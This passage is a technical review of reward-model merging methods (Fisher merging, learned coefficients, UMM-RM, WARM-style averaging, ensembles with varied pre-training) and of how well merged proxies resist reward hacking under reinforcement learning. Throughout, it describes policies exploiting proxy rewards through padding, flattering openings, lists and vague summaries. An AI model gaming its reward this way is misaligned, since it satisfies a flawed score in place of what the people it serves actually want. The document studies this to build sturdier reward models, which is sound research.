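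The factor σ(1 − σ) is 0.25 for a tie, 0.21 when the model gives one answer a 70% chance, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0196 at 98%. Near-ties therefore count most. Suppose two reward models have equal squared derivatives for some weight, but the first typically ranks pairs with probability 0.98 and the second with 0.70. The first model's share of the average is

0.0196 / (0.0196 + 0.21) = 8.5%

If the weight is 1.0 in the first model and 0.2 in the second, the Fisher merge gives 0.27 and the plain mean gives 0.6.

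Human labels do not appear in the formula. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the curvature of the likelihood, which is the same whichever side wins. Some implementations use the stored labels anyway, which can give a very different result. If a model gives 98% probability to the answer labeled worse, the squared factor is 0.98², or about 0.96, which is 49 times the correct value of 0.0196. Such pairs could dominate the estimate on data with many wrong labels.

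### Overconfidence or a larger scale

In the example, Fisher merging seems to give less weight to an overconfident model. This would be useful if one run had memorised its training pairs, because that run would rank those pairs with high confidence and so lose influence. But a reward model can also look confident just because its scores are larger, and a larger scale changes the derivatives too.

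Doubling the weights in a model's output head doubles all its scores without changing how it ranks answers. In the layers below the head, every derivative of D doubles, so its square quadruples. If the model gave a pair's ranking a probability of 0.70, that probability rises to 0.84 and σ(1 − σ) falls from 0.21 to 0.13, so the pair's contribution to F becomes 2.5 times as large. For a pair at 0.98, the fall in σ(1 − σ) outweighs the quadrupling, and the contribution drops to about a twelfth. Stretching the scores raises a pair's contribution in these layers until the model's probability reaches about 0.92, then lowers it. In the head itself, the derivative is the difference between the two answers' features, which doubling the head doesn't change, so the contribution only falls.

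This can reverse the result in the example. If the two models give similar judgments and the first is more confident only because its head is 4.6 times as large, its squared derivatives in the lower layers are 21 times as large. Its share in those layers is then 66% instead of 8.5%. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) has a similar result for labels, in which multiplying the reward gap by a factor multiplies the maximum information one label can carry by the square of that factor.

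A developer should therefore put the reward models on a common scale before computing Fisher values. Otherwise, the weights partly reflect arbitrary units. WARM's runs might also need this correction, since their learning rates differed by up to a factor of ten and some runs may have become more confident than others.

### Features that only one run learned

WARM's toy model, which gives each feature a lower-layer value and a head weight, suggests another problem. The score's derivative with respect to each of these is proportional to the other. In a run that missed the feature, both are zero, so both derivatives and their Fisher values are also zero. The merge therefore takes the feature only from the runs that learned it, and one run out of six is enough to give it full influence, as with TIES.

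Real runs rarely miss a feature completely. Suppose one run has 1 for both numbers and another has 0.2 for both, and that the factor σ(1 − σ) is similar. Their Fisher values are then in the ratio 1 to 0.04, and each merged number is

(1 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.2) / 1.04 = 0.97

With Fisher merging, the feature's influence is 0.97², or 0.94, compared with 0.52 for a prediction ensemble and 0.36 for the plain mean. Fisher merging therefore removes most of the shrinking that, in WARM's theory, protects an averaged reward model from memorised labels.

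The discount for confident pairs has the opposite effect, but it may be too weak. If only one run responds to an odd feature of a mislabelled pair, its Fisher values for the corresponding weights may be tiny, but it can still dominate the average of those weights because the other runs' values are even smaller and only the ratio matters. Adding a small constant to every Fisher value would help, because it pulls the merge towards the plain mean wherever all the values are low. It is unknown which effect is stronger in a real reward model, but WARM's flipped-label test would be an easy way to find out.

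Unequal weights also cancel less noise. If two runs have independent errors of the same size, the plain mean halves the error variance, while shares of 8.5% and 91.5% leave 84% of it. Fisher weighting offsets this loss only if the model with the lower Fisher value for a parameter also has the larger error in that parameter.

### The choice of answers

A Fisher value reflects a weight's effect only on the answers used to compute it. Matena and Raffel compute theirs from each model's training data, which for a reward model means preference pairs. Suppose some weights affect the score only when an answer repeats the same flattering phrase many times. If no training pair contains such an answer, every model's Fisher value for these weights is close to zero, and small chance differences determine the ratio between them. A policy trained with reinforcement learning may later start to produce such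 answers.

The usual handling of very small Fisher values could make this worse. When these were all near zero for a weight, Matena and Raffel copied the weight from one chosen model. This choice made little difference in their tests, but they tested on data similar to the data used to estimate the Fisher values. In a reward model, copying would mean not averaging the weights that may matter most once a policy has drifted. Matena and Raffel also mention averaging with only the λᵢ, which seems safer here and gives the plain mean if the λᵢ are equal.

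A developer could instead estimate the values on answers from a policy that has already drifted. The formula needs no preference labels, so the developer can sample pairs of answers from the policy, score them with each reward model, and average σ(D)(1 − σ(D)) times the squared derivative. This takes about as much compute as using training pairs. The sample should probably mix answers from before and after the drift, because the flattering phrase's effect on the margin largely cancels if both answers in a pair repeat it equally often.

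But a high Fisher value shows only that a model's predictions depend on a weight, whether or not they should. If one reward model has learned to score the phrase highly and the others' scores barely depend on it, the estimate on policy samples may give that model the largest share in the average of the weights responsible, as in the toy example. If the phrase raises the model's scores so much that it ranks nearly every such pair with 98% confidence, the discount lowers its share again. Merging could therefore strengthen or weaken the flaw, depending on how strong it was to begin with, and there is no way to tell which has happened without a gold judge to check the resulting policy.

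### Fisher values for models trained by reinforcement learning

Two papers from the summer of 2026 disagree about whether models trained by reinforcement learning merge well. One of them uses Fisher values as part of a remedy.

*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, June 2026) studies language models trained by reinforcement learning on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. This training left 70% to 86% of the weights practically unchanged in six of the paper's seven reinforcement-learning models, and 47% in the seventh. The changes in different models were nearly orthogonal, even when both models had learned mathematics. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, for some of the merged pairs.

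| Pair | Shared base model | Average of the two models' scores | Linear merge | SAR-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 1.5B, first pair | 33.9 | 60.2 | 47.3 | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.5B, third pair | 33.9 | 65.2 | 48.3 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7B, first pair | 71.5 | 76.3 | 63.0 | 70.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 1.5B | 33.9 | 49.0 | 45.3 | not tested |
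| Supervised fine-tuning, 7B | 71.5 | 58.5 | 71.9 | not tested |

SAR-Merging adds the two models' changes wherever they agree in sign or only one model changed the weight. Where the signs conflict, it keeps only the change from the model with the higher Fisher value. It then randomly drops some of the small changes that only one model made and rescales, as in DARE. Although only about 6% of the weights were in conflict for the first 7B pair, leaving out the Fisher step lowered accuracy on MATH from 70.8% to 63.5%.

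This is good evidence that Fisher values can settle conflicts, but we can infer little from it about Fisher merging, because Wu and colleagues left that method out of their comparison. They also suggest estimating the values on samples from GSM8K, one of the benchmarks they report, so the gains may be partly specific to familiar data. For reward models trained on the same preferences, opposite changes are often noise, and SAR-Merging would keep one of them in full where a plain mean would cancel them.

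The contrast between the two kinds of training is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Task arithmetic beat the two models' average GSM8K score for two of the three small reinforcement-learning pairs, and all the standard merges of the small supervised pair scored below the pair's average on MATH. The large supervised pair appears to gain on MATH because one weak model, at 45.5%, pulled down the pair's average. Strangely, the linear merge of the first 7B pair scored 8.5 points below the base model, even though it contains only a fraction of each of two changes that separately improved that model. The linear results for two different 1.5B pairs are also identical, which may be a copying error. An independent replication would be valuable.

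The July paper, *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* by Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), reports the opposite. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning, then merged pairs of models trained on different tasks. The average score of the reinforcement-learning models fell by 17% with the plain mean and by 7% with TIES. The supervised models lost 26% and 23% when recomputed from the individual task scores, compared with the published 22% and 19%.

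Ren and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to smaller weight changes. On mathematics, reinforcement learning moved the weights a distance of 0.78, compared with 6.50 for supervised training. Under Song and Zheng's bound, the maximum possible loss from averaging is about seventy times smaller for models that lie eight times closer together. However, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, code and instructions before reinforcement learning, and they describe no such step for the supervised models. If the merged models already shared these three skills, averaging could hardly remove them. This preparation did not include the puzzles, and on those the plain average cut the reinforcement-learning score from 85.2 to 37.8.

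The papers may disagree partly because they merged different kinds of models. Most of Wu and colleagues' pairs were trained on the same subject by separate projects, and the 7B models had also used different algorithms. Ren and colleagues used one recipe to train models for different tasks. Independent runs on the same task may find solutions that merge poorly, while runs on different tasks may interfere less. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues also merged a mathematics model with a coding model, and the linear merge cut the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 36.6% to 15.2%.

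This dispute mostly doesn't affect ordinary reward models, which learn from labelled pairs by supervised training. It matters for judges that write out their reasoning and learn by reinforcement learning to reach the right verdict. Merging several runs of one such judge to cancel their errors resembles the case in which Wu and colleagues saw failures, so WARM's success may not carry over. Merging judges for different subjects is closer to the experiments of Ren and colleagues. Their task most similar to judging asks a model to order pairs of search results. On that task, plain averaging lowered the score from 55.7 to 54.4 for models trained by reinforcement learning and from 52.8 to 51.6 for models trained by supervised learning, so reinforcement learning gave no visible advantage. Before merging such judges, a developer can test models along the straight line between them and compare each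 with the base model and both judges. If accuracy dips in the middle, it is safer to let the judges vote separately, though that requires running all of them.

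## Learned coefficients: the UMM-RM experiment

A developer can also fit the merging coefficients to data, so that better reward models get larger shares of the average. The merged weights are then

θ(merged) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_Mθ_M

where the coefficients usually add up to 1.

### Fitting coefficients to preference pairs

Greedy soups, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, are the simplest version. The developer ranks the models by accuracy on held-out data, tries adding them to the average in that order, and keeps each one only if it improves the merged model's accuracy. Each of the k models kept gets a coefficient of 1/k, and the others get zero. Ramé and colleagues suggested this method for WARM but did not try it. It would probably have helped little, since the choice of models hardly affected accuracy there.

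A finer search tries many combinations of coefficients and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on held-out pairs. In steps of 0.1, there are 66 combinations for three models, 3,003 for six and 92,378 for ten. Each combination requires a separate merge and evaluation, so the search is practical only for small pools.

Gradient descent copes with larger pools. The developer freezes the reward models and adjusts only the coefficients to lower the Bradley-Terry loss of the merged model. If the network is close to linear in its weights, the merged model's score gap on a pair is roughly

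D ≈ a₁D₁ + a₂D₂ + … + a_MD_M

where Dᵢ is model i's own gap. Fitting the coefficients is then almost the same as logistic regression with the models' score gaps as inputs. The procedure is cheap and needs few pairs, because it fits only a handful of numbers.

The choice of pairs matters a great deal, though. A model that has memorised its training pairs has large, correct gaps on them, so a fit on those pairs will give it a larger share. The fit can also get the scale wrong if the coefficients don't have to add up to 1. The gap size with the lowest loss is about 1.1 at 75% accuracy and about 2.2 at 90%, so a reward model that gets 90% of its training pairs right but only 75% of new ones would end up with scores twice as large as they should be.

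### The cost of uneven coefficients

Suppose the scores of M reward models have independent errors, each with variance s². The error of the weighted average has variance

s² × (a₁² + a₂² + … + a_M²)

With equal coefficients this is s²/M. The effective number of models, meaning the number of equally weighted models that would cancel as much noise, is therefore

1 / (a₁² + a₂² + … + a_M²)

If the coefficients are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their squares add up to 0.54, so merging the three models reduces noise only as much as merging 1.85 equally weighted ones.

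The formula applies to averaged scores, but it should also hold roughly for averaged weights. Xie and colleagues compared merged value models with weighted prediction ensembles, and the two gave nearly identical rewards on a trade-off involving harmlessness.

Uneven coefficients can still help if some models are much noisier than others. The best coefficients are then inversely proportional to each model's error variance. The table shows the error variance of the average for three models of varying quality.

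| Error variances of the three models | Plain mean | Coefficients 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Best coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.333 | 0.540 | 0.333 |
| 1, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.400 | 0.552 | 0.393 |
| 1, 3.5, 7 | 1.278 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

In the middle row, the worst model has 40% more error variance than the best, yet ideal coefficients improve on the plain mean by less than 2%. In the last row, the plain mean is worse than the best model alone, and fitting the coefficients helps a lot. Reward models trained with the same recipe on the same preferences are probably closer to the middle row.

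A developer also has to estimate the coefficients, and a small set of pairs gives poor estimates. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of 1.4 points. Comparing models on the same pairs reduces this error somewhat, but models whose accuracies differ by less than a point would still be hard to tell apart. A wrong guess in the middle row can easily lose more than the 2% that could be gained.

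### Why entropy is a doubtful target for a reward model

*AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fits coefficients without labels. It starts from task arithmetic and gives each task vector its own coefficient, or one for each layer. It then adjusts the coefficients by gradient descent to minimise the entropy of the merged model's predictions on test inputs. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, and ranges from zero when one option has all the probability to a maximum when all options are equally likely.

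This worked well for eight image classifiers trained for different tasks. The merged model averaged 80.1% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for task arithmetic and 72.9% for TIES, each with its best single coefficient. Training one model on all eight tasks gave 88.9%. Yang and colleagues justify the objective by showing that inputs with lower prediction entropy also tend to have lower loss.

For a reward model, the prediction is the probability σ(D) that the first answer wins, so the entropy of a pair is

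H(D) = −σ(D) log σ(D) − (1 − σ(D)) log(1 − σ(D))

It depends only on the size of the score gap, whichever answer is actually better.

| Size of the gap | Entropy | Loss if the ranking is right | Loss if the ranking is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Multiplying every score by a number above 1 therefore always lowers the entropy without changing the order of any two answers. If the coefficients are unconstrained, gradient descent can keep enlarging them. If they must add up to 1, it can shift weight to the model with the largest scores. For example, if two reward models are identical except that one has an output head twice as large, they rank all answers identically, but minimising entropy would put all the weight on the one with the larger head.

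The correlation that Yang and colleagues found doesn't remove this problem. Stretching all the gaps doesn't necessarily make a reward model more accurate, even though any one reward model probably also ranks pairs with large gaps more accurately than pairs with small ones.

In reinforcement learning, the larger scores would also weaken the KL penalty and let the policy drift further. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation before computing the entropy would prevent the method from scaling them all up equally. Even so, running the method on answers from a drifted policy would make the reward model more confident about the answers it is most likely to score wrongly.

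### Learned and fixed coefficients in language models

*CoMerge* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) compares learned and fixed coefficients on language models that write answers. It merges five specialists, in safety, instruction following, mathematics, coding and multilingual tasks. CoMerge builds its own preference pair for each of 5,000 prompts. The relevant specialist writes the preferred answer, and a task arithmetic merge with λ = 0.4 writes the rejected one. CoMerge then fits the coefficients with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. On the largest model it fits 1,445 coefficients, one for each specialist in each of 289 groups of weights.

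The scores below are averages over the five skills. A score of 1 means the merged model matches the specialists. Each CoMerge figure comes from one training run.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.911 | 0.954 | 0.923 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.954 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| TIES | 0.949 | 0.960 | 0.918 |
| DARE | 0.908 | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| AdaMerging, adapted to text | 0.979 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
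| CoMerge | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.934 |
| DPO on all the weights | 0.998 | 0.962 | 0.930 |

CoMerge beat the plain mean by 0.086 on the largest model, but by only 0.017 and 0.011 on the other two. On Gemma, CoMerge averaged 0.932 over three runs, level with RegMean++, a method that matches the outputs of each layer. AdaMerging, which Zheng and colleagues adapted by minimising the entropy of the merged model's next-word predictions, did well on the largest model but scored below the plain mean on Gemma.

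Not all of the gain comes from learning the coefficients. CoMerge first discards all but the largest 10% of each specialist's weight changes and compresses some of what remains, while most of the other methods use the full changes. The adapted AdaMerging uses the same preprocessing, so comparing it with CoMerge comes closer to isolating the effect of the objective. Even in that comparison, CoMerge used a learning rate of 0.01 and AdaMerging 0.001, so CoMerge's coefficients could move several times further from their starting values.

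On the largest model, changing the preference pairs lowered the score more than reducing the number of coefficients. Zheng and colleagues scored 0.997 with 289 coefficients per specialist and 0.982 with one. When they kept all 289 but took the rejected answers from the base model instead of the task arithmetic merge, the score fell to 0.950, below ordinary task arithmetic. Those pairs no longer showed the errors that merging causes.

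The coefficients can only adjust to errors that appear in the data, and ordinary preference pairs rarely contain the kinds of answers involved in reward hacking. This suggests that a developer who wants a more robust reward model would need pairs that include such answers.

When models have different skills, there are also good reasons, unrelated to noise, to use uneven coefficients. In *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) merge image classifiers once and count how often each specialist is right where the merged model is wrong. They then merge the specialists again, with larger coefficients for those whose skills suffered most. With 20 tasks, this raised the mean accuracy of task arithmetic from 73.3% to 76.0% on the larger of two networks. With 100 tasks, the gain was only 0.3 points.

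This rule could backfire when applied to reward models for the same task. If the developer did the count on training pairs with wrong labels, the largest coefficients would go to the runs that had memorised those labels. The method uses held-out data, which avoids rewarding memorisation, but a run that had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes could still get a larger coefficient.

A safer approach is to start with equal coefficients and change them only when there is evidence for doing so. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that were each trained on a different reward. A user compares pairs of answers, and the coefficients come from a Bayesian estimate of how much the user values each reward. With no comparisons, the result is a plain average.

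After 100 comparisons, simulated users preferred the personalised merge to the plain mean in 91.7% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. The users wanted different things, so no single merge could suit them all. The coefficients varied less between samples of feedback than maximum-likelihood estimates did, but users often preferred the answers from the maximum-likelihood merges. For reward models with nearly equal accuracy, a similar estimate would probably stay close to the plain mean.

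### How UMM-RM builds and merges its experts

Unlike these studies, *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) fits coefficients for a reward model and then trains a policy against it. The paper was first published in December 2025 and revised in October 2026.

Fu and Xue's method uses a mixture of experts, a network that contains several versions, called experts, of some layers. They make eight copies of the feed-forward layer in each block of an ordinary language model, which processes each token separately. One copy, the shared expert, processes every token and supplies 75% of the layer's output. For each token, a small router picks two, four or six of the other seven copies, which together supply the remaining 25%. All eight start out identical and become different during training, partly because the router sends them different tokens.

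Fu and Xue train this network on human preferences from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with answers and human judgements. They then merge the experts in each layer into one:

θ(merged) = 0.75·θ(shared) + a₁θ₁ + … + a₇θ₇

aₑ = 0.25 × exp(vₑ) / (exp(v₁) + … + exp(v₇))

The seven numbers v start at zero, which gives each routed expert a coefficient of 0.25/7, or 0.036. Fu and Xue fit these numbers on 1,000 preference pairs sampled from the reward model's training data, with everything else frozen. The shared expert's coefficient stays at 0.75.

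The merged reward model is the same size as an ordinary one and takes the same computation to run, whereas an ensemble of four has to score every answer four times. Training the merged model takes more computation than training an ordinary one. Feed-forward layers hold about 70% of the 1.1 billion weights of TinyLlama, one of the models in the study. If Fu and Xue copied all of these layers, the network had about 6.4 billion weights during training. With six routed experts active, each token passes through seven feed-forward layers per block instead of one, so training probably takes more computation than training four ordinary reward models.

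### Reinforcement learning against UMM-RM

Fu and Xue trained policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for 3,000 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.01. A larger reward model based on LLaMA2-13B provided the gold reward. They tested four base models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

With an ordinary TinyLlama reward model, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose early and then collapsed. With UMM-RM, the gold reward peaked higher and then declined, but it ended well above the ordinary model's. Versions trained with four or six active experts resisted reward hacking better than the version with two.

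They also compared UMM-RM on TinyLlama with ensembles of four reward models trained from different seeds, and with a WARM merge of three models trained with different learning rates. The ensembles used either the mean of the four scores, the lowest score, or a score with a penalty subtracted for disagreement. The UMM-RM versions with four and six experts generally had higher gold rewards than all of these. The two-expert version also did better than the ensembles overall, though its curve crossed that of the mean ensemble at some points.

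The comparison with WARM is weak because it covers only the gold-reward curves on one base model. WARM's own experiments also showed larger benefits with six reward models than with two. In addition, the comparison varies only the learning rate and omits the different starting checkpoints that WARM's recipe uses to make the models' errors differ.

The scale of the rewards could explain part of the result. Fu and Xue shift all the scores so that each curve starts at zero, but this doesn't remove differences in scale. An earlier version of the paper reports that policies reached higher KL values when the reward model had fewer experts, and that beyond a KL of 150 they tended to write meaningless answers. The policies trained with more experts in the reward model may therefore have kept their quality partly because they stayed closer to the starting policy.

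Fu and Xue also trained policies on the mixture of experts without merging it. With four active experts, policies trained on the merged model reached high gold rewards earlier and then stayed fairly stable. With six, their gold reward peaked higher but later declined, while the gold reward of policies trained on the unmerged model generally kept rising to the end. Merging saved computation in the six-expert case but seems to have made the reward model easier to exploit late in training. Part of UMM-RM's advantage over ordinary reward models may come from training with many experts, before any merging.

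The earlier version also included best-of-N tests. On TinyLlama, the win rate rose quickly up to N = 16 and then levelled off, and reward models with more experts ended with higher win rates. As in WARM's best-of-N tests, quality did not fall at large N.

### Accuracy against a weak baseline

UMM-RM also had higher preference accuracy than ordinary reward models. The table gives results for two of the base models on Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness pairs and on WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions.

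| Base model | Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Ordinary | 38.6 | 65.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | UMM-RM, two experts | 48.8 | 66.8 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | UMM-RM, six experts | 50.8 | 67.2 | 58.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary | 48.0 | 44.6 | 50.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | UMM-RM, two experts | 54.6 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | UMM-RM, six experts | 55.2 | 54.8 | 57.8 |

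The largest gain, 12.2 points for Qwen on harmlessness, only raises accuracy from 38.6% to 50.8%, which is about chance. Reversing the ordinary Qwen model's choices would have given 61.4% accuracy, higher than any version of UMM-RM achieved on this test. Something probably went wrong with this baseline, so the gain is weak evidence about merging.

The ensembles are a better baseline. On helpfulness with TinyLlama, the ordinary model scored 44.6%, the mean ensemble 55.0%, and UMM-RM 54.2%, 55.2% and 57.6% with two, four and six experts. The harmlessness and helpfulness tests have 500 pairs each, so an accuracy in this range has a standard error of about 2.2 points. On WebGPT, the six-expert version scored 60.8%, at most 0.2 points more than the best ensemble. UMM-RM is thus about as accurate as the ensembles, and perhaps slightly more accurate with six experts.

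### A gold judge trained on the same preferences

Fu and Xue trained the gold judge on the same preference data as the proxies, so both may have learned the same biases from the human labellers. The gold reward can still reveal errors that a small model makes and a large one doesn't, but it probably misses many that come from the data. WARM's gold judge had a similar limitation, because its training labels came from PaLM-L, as the proxies' labels did.

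For a more independent check, Fu and Xue had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compare the finished TinyLlama policies' answers in pairs. The policy trained on the four-expert version lost to the one trained on the mean ensemble, although the four-expert version had generally led in gold reward. A comparison by one language model doesn't settle which policy is better, but it shows that the ranking of the methods depends on the judge and that UMM-RM's advantage over a plain ensemble is less certain than the gold-reward curves suggest.

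### The coefficients probably stayed almost equal

Fu and Xue fit the coefficients for at most 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001. They name Adam as the optimiser for fine-tuning the language model and for training the reward model, but no version of the paper names the optimiser for the coefficients. If it was Adam again, each step changed a value of v by roughly the learning rate at most, because Adam divides the gradient by its recent typical size. After 200 steps, each value could then have moved by only about

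200 × 0.0001 = 0.02

Even if one value of v rose to 0.02 and the other six fell to −0.02, the favoured expert's coefficient would rise from 0.0357 to 0.0370. For comparison, CoMerge's schedule allows its coefficients to move by up to about 1.4.

Plain gradient descent would hardly change this. The gradient would have to average more than 1 to move v by more than 0.02 in 200 steps. Each routed expert has a coefficient of only 0.036, so in the linear approximation, a gradient that large would require score gaps to change by at least 28 points when one expert is given the entire routed share at full strength. Gaps in a trained reward model are usually far smaller.

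So unless Fu and Xue used an unusual optimiser or the reported learning rate is wrong, UMM-RM is in practice a merge with fixed coefficients, 0.75 for the shared expert and about 0.036 for each routed expert. Its results would then be evidence about training with a shared expert and averaging afterwards, but would provide almost no evidence about learned coefficients. Fu and Xue could have checked this without extra training by evaluating the merge before fitting (v = 0), which already has equal coefficients for the routed experts, but they don't report results for it.

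A longer fit might not have been better, because the 1,000 pairs come from data that the experts had already been trained on for three passes. It would have favoured experts that had memorised those pairs.

### The shared expert's coefficient

Fu and Xue set the shared expert's coefficient to 0.75 by hand, and it is the one coefficient that clearly differs from equal weighting. They also tried three other values with TinyLlama and six active experts. The table adds the effective number of models, calculated with equal coefficients for the seven routed experts.

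| Shared expert | Each routed expert | Effective number | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.129 | 7.95 | Declined late in training while the proxy reward rose |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 3.50 | Highest at the last step |
| 0.75 | 0.036 | 1.75 | Highest peak, then a decline |
| 0.9 | 0.014 | 1.23 | Lowest at the last step |

With the shared expert's weight at 0.1, the merge is almost a plain mean of the eight experts, which would give each of them 0.125, and the policy hacked the merged reward model. This may not count against the plain mean, because Fu and Xue normally use the same weight in training and in merging. If they did so here, the experts merged at 0.1 differ from those merged at 0.75. During training at 0.1, the shared expert supplied only a tenth of each layer's output, so the network had to rely much more on the routed experts.

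The effective number is also less meaningful here than for separately trained reward models. The experts were trained together as parts of one network, and the shared expert processed every token while the others processed only those the router sent them, so their errors are unlikely to be independent or equal in size. The shared expert may be the best of the eight, which would justify giving it a large coefficient.

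One could test this by merging a single trained set of experts in three ways: with equal coefficients for all eight, with 0.75 for the shared expert and equal shares for the rest, and with coefficients fitted on held-out pairs until the loss stops falling. Training policies against each merge at several KL coefficients, and scoring them with a gold judge trained on other data, would show whether fitted coefficients have any advantage over fixed ones.

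## Flaws that all the merged models share

If the coefficients of a merge are non-negative and add up to 1, no choice of them can remove a mistake that all the merged models make.

### Why averaging keeps a unanimous mistake

To first order, the merged model's score gap between two answers is the weighted sum of the individual models' gaps. If the coefficients are nonnegative and sum to one, this sum lies between the smallest and largest individual gaps. So if every model scores the worse answer higher, the merged model does too. Leaving some models out doesn't help, because the best possible result is the gap of the least mistaken model, which still favors the worse answer.

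Suppose three reward models judge summaries. The table shows how much the score changes when a summary gains 100 words of padding or opens with a compliment to the reader, neither of which makes it better.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Plain mean | Coefficients 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words of padding | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.32 |
| Opening compliment | +0.9 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.15 |

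The plain mean cancels the effect of the compliment, because the models err in different directions on it, but it still rewards padding. Giving 70% of the weight to Model 3, which rewards length least, lowers the padding bonus to 0.32 but lets the compliment affect the score again. No allowed coefficients can bring the padding bonus below 0.2.

With a smaller length bonus, a policy can still raise its score by padding, but it needs more words to do so. Gaining 3.2 points from padding alone takes 640 extra words under the plain mean and 1,000 under the uneven merge.

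Many errors are only partly shared. If each model's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the weighted average has variance

s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)(a₁² + a₂² + … + a_M²)]

Adding models reduces only the part of the error variance that the models don't share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five equally weighted models leaves 68% of a single model's variance, and averaging an unlimited number would leave 60%. With a correlation of 0.3, five models leave 44%. Training models that make different mistakes can therefore help more than adding any number of similar ones.

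TIES and Fisher merging set the models' proportions separately for each weight, so the limit on the score gap does not apply to them exactly. But both generally keep a change that all the models made, whether it is right or reflects a shared flaw.

### When the approximation fails

Ramé and colleagues justify this approximation with a Taylor expansion, which is accurate when the models' weights are close together. The next term shows what the approximation leaves out. If two models have weights θ̄ + δ and θ̄ − δ, where θ̄ is their plain mean, then

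merged gap ≈ average of the two gaps − ½ δᵀHδ

Here H contains the second derivatives of the score gap at θ̄, so the correction measures how sharply the gap curves between the two models. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the correction, so it is largest for distant models, which are also the most likely to merge badly. The correction can push the merged gap outside the range of the individual gaps and even reverse its sign, and nothing in the formula makes the correction favour the better answer.

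WARM's p² argument describes this kind of correction, but the correction doesn't reduce a flaw that every run learns, because p and p² are then both 1. The toy model has one exception. If two runs learn the same preference for length in different hidden units, averaging halves each unit's value and its output weight, so each unit contributes a quarter of the original effect and the two together contribute half. This is less likely when the runs share a starting point, and the merge would weaken good judgements stored in different units just as much.

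Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, WARM will probably do the same. They suggest that other methods, such as retraining the last layer, may be necessary.

### Ensembles with different pre-training

The main evidence on shared errors comes from prediction ensembles. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward models make more varied mistakes when they differ in pre-training as well as in fine-tuning. They pre-trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. Fine-tuning each model five times on each task gave 25 reward models per task and size.

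The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pre-training each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models also gave higher scores to the answers a model picked if they shared its pre-training. This suggests that some errors come from pre-training, so varying only the fine-tuning can't remove them.

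Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in pre-training with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. The table shows how often Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-N selection beat summaries from the starting policy. These results are for ensembles that averaged the scores of the largest reward models. The researchers used a T5 reward model with 11 billion parameters to judge the summaries.

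| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pre-training | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pre-training | 90.0% |

Varying only the fine-tuning gave 2.0 points of the 4.7-point gain. Under reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pre-training also reached higher gold rewards than ensembles with shared pre-training at the same KL. Their gold reward fell during optimisation only when they consisted of the smallest models, while it fell for many of the ensembles with shared pre-training. In writing factually consistent summaries, however, the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally well.

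The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM-2-Large as a judge, which was not trained on those data. Ensembles still beat single models under PaLM-2-Large, but it detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge had. This is further evidence that a gold judge trained on the proxy's data can miss flaws it shares with the proxy.

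### What the ensembles still rewarded

The policies' answers showed habits that even the ensembles with different pre-training encouraged. In the helpfulness task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original posts. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

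The preference data showed only weak signs of some of these habits. For example, preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and reinforcement learning greatly amplified this difference. Lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so the preference for lists didn't come from a simple imbalance in the labels.

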